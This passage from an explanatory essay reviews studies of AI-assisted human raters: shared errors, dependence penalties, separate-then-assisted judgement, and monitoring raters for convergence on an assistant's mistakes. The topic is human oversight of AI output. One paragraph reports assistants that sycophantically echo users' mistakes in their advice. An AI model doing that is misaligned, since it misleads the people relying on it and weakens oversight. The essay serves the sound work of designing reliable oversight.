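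The researchers then split raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. Nine groups saw different parts of the model's output, and one worked unaided. One group saw only the search results and the quotations the model had selected as evidence. On the difficult sentences that the model had judged correctly, this group was right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. Where the model was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, so there was no sign of harm. Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did even better when the model was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments, a simple form of debate, neither helped nor harmed.

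Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when evidence-assisted raters handled the difficult sentences. On those sentences, a single assisted rater was right 75.1% of the time and the majority was right 84.5% of the time, so the raters can't all have been making the same mistakes. But the researchers didn't compare how correlated the raters' errors were with and without help.

By a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In that later round, showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the model's full output with its verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. A developer should therefore retest an assistant as raters gain experience.

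### Help that made errors less alike

In an experiment on lung cancer diagnosis, AI help had the opposite effect on shared errors. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 336 medical trainees to four groups, and each trainee judged 30 scans. Some had AI help during a short training workshop, some while judging, some at both stages and some at neither. The AI marked the suspicious spot, listed its features and estimated the probability of cancer. The trainees had to decide when to reject a wrong estimate, although the experiment wasn't a test of checking AI output.

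The researchers formed majorities of three within each group and compared their accuracy with what it would have been if the members' errors were independent. They call the shortfall the dependence penalty. For three people with accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃, and error rates q = 1 − p, the independent figure is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂q₃ + p₁q₂p₃ + q₁p₂p₃

| AI help | One trainee | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent | Dependence penalty (points) |
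|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
| While judging only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |

AI help made individual raters more accurate, whether they received it while judging or during training. Help while judging also made their remaining errors less alike, but help during training slightly increased the penalty.

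A second measure, the common-error index, counts how many others in the group made the same mistake. It fell from 47.1 without help to 25.7 with help while judging. More accurate people make fewer mistakes to share, so the index would have dropped somewhat anyway. If errors had been spread across scans at random, the counts would have been about 27 and 20. The actual counts were about 1.8 times the random level without help and 1.3 times with it, so greater accuracy explains only part of the fall. With help only in training, the count was still 1.7 times the random level.

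The contrast with Raters A and B may arise because the trainees started with many shared misconceptions, which an assistant that was usually right could correct. A and B start with different strengths, which the same kind of assistant could suppress. The AI was also wrong on only five of the 30 scans, too few to show much about whether the trainees converged on its mistakes. The trainees didn't just copy the AI, since those who had help only while judging departed from its classification 67% of the time when it was wrong and 23% when it was right.

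Some of the benefit lasted after the help ended. In a second experiment, trainees who had AI help on the first 15 scans got 87.7% of the next 15 right without it, compared with 77.8% for those who never had help. Their dependence penalty was half as large.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A rater who records a judgement before seeing any advice can't copy the assistant's mistakes. If A, B and the assistant in the opening example all judge separately, and their errors are independent within each type of flaw, together they will flag 97.7% of flaws. Including the assistant also adds false alarms. If it wrongly flags 10% of sound pictures, as A and B each do, the share of these pictures with at least one false alarm rises from 19% to 27%, which gives adjudicators more work.

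*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with having a person and an AI judge separately, again with a second person to decide when they disagreed. The ten data sets, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, included medical diagnosis, deepfakes and the truth of news headlines. None involved checking an AI system's work. Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

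The method's advantage came from cases where the AI was right. People whose own answer differed from correct advice adopted the advice 34% of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice. If the first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people deciding whether to keep their own first answer.

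That is a serious weakness in oversight, which is meant to catch the AI's errors. The developer can keep the separate first judgements but send a rater's objection and the evidence to an adjudicator, instead of asking another person to vote without seeing the evidence. Cases where the first person and the AI agree also need random checks, because the method accepts those verdicts without review.

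Recording a rater's first answer is useful even if they later see AI advice. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of online reviews swayed people most when they came first, and often changed nothing once people had read the reviews themselves. But an answer given after seeing the advice isn't independent of it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made an estimate moved it about halfway towards the AI's, and further under time pressure. The developer should therefore store both answers.

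The assistant shouldn't see the rater's first answer either. In an experiment with a survival-ranking task, *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) found that assistants repeated some of the users' mistakes in their advice, and that users did worse when the advice repeated more of their mistakes.

Judging twice takes longer, and raters may put little effort into a first answer if they know that help is coming. Paying them for correct first answers on seeded items could counter the second problem. Incentives can also change how people use advice. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 people, a new incentive scheme reduced over-reliance on AI.

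For most error detection, a sensible default is to collect a rater's unaided judgement, show the rater evidence without a verdict, and then collect a second judgement. If unaided raters do no better than chance on a type of flaw, their first answers contain little useful information to preserve, so the developer can show the help from the start. In Berger's data, advice with explanations beat separate judgement only in some tests on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time.

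### Different assistants for different raters

Giving each rater a different assistant only partly makes their errors independent, because models from different companies often fail on the same items. With the error correlation of 0.60 that Shi and colleagues found, two models are equivalent to only 2 / 1.6 = 1.25 independent ones, a loss similar to the one in AI juries.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between three older models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. That figure overstates how similar the models' mistakes are, because on each question Spiro subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast, so even two forecasters who answered "40%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro found no detectable effect of the models' biases on expert human forecasts after ChatGPT's release, but the study had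 only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

Varying the kind of help is probably more useful. For the medical summaries, one rater's assistant could retrieve the passages about doses and another's the passages about warnings, while a third rater works unaided. The two assisted raters are then directed to different parts of the notes, and the unaided rater can catch what both assistants miss. Showing one person several assistants' verdicts is less promising. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people became more confident after consulting a panel of three AI advisers, and a developer could mistake that confidence for independent confirmation.

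The developer also has to decide which raters should work without AI help. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people's attitudes to AI were a better predictor of how well they reviewed its suggestions than demographic factors were. Testing each rater with and without help is more direct than relying on attitudes or demographics. A rater who catches unusual flaws alone but stops flagging them when using an assistant is more valuable without one.

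### Monitoring for convergence

To check whether AI help is making raters' errors alike, the developer should have them judge a random share of their items, perhaps one in ten, without it. Some of the flaws planted in test items should be ones the assistant is known to miss, because agreement on easy items is weak evidence that raters' errors have become alike.

| Measure | Sign of convergence |
|---|---|
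| Hit rate on flaws the assistant misses | Lower with help than without |
| Share of raters' wrong answers that match the assistant's | Higher with help than without |
| Error correlation or dependence penalty, on comparable items | Rises over time |
| Coverage of seeded flaws | Falls while individual accuracy rises or stays level |

A fall as large as the one in Shi's data, from about 36% to 21%, is easy to detect. With 160 judgements of different flawed items in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about five percentage points. Ten raters could supply those judgements by each judging 16 items with help and 16 without.

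If the hit rate falls only when raters have the assistant's help, the developer can remove the assistant's verdict or show it later. If the rate has also fallen on unaided items, raters may have learned the assistant's habits, and hiding the verdict may not be enough to make them notice what they used to. The developer then needs raters who haven't worked with that assistant, and should compare the flaws they find with those the existing raters find.
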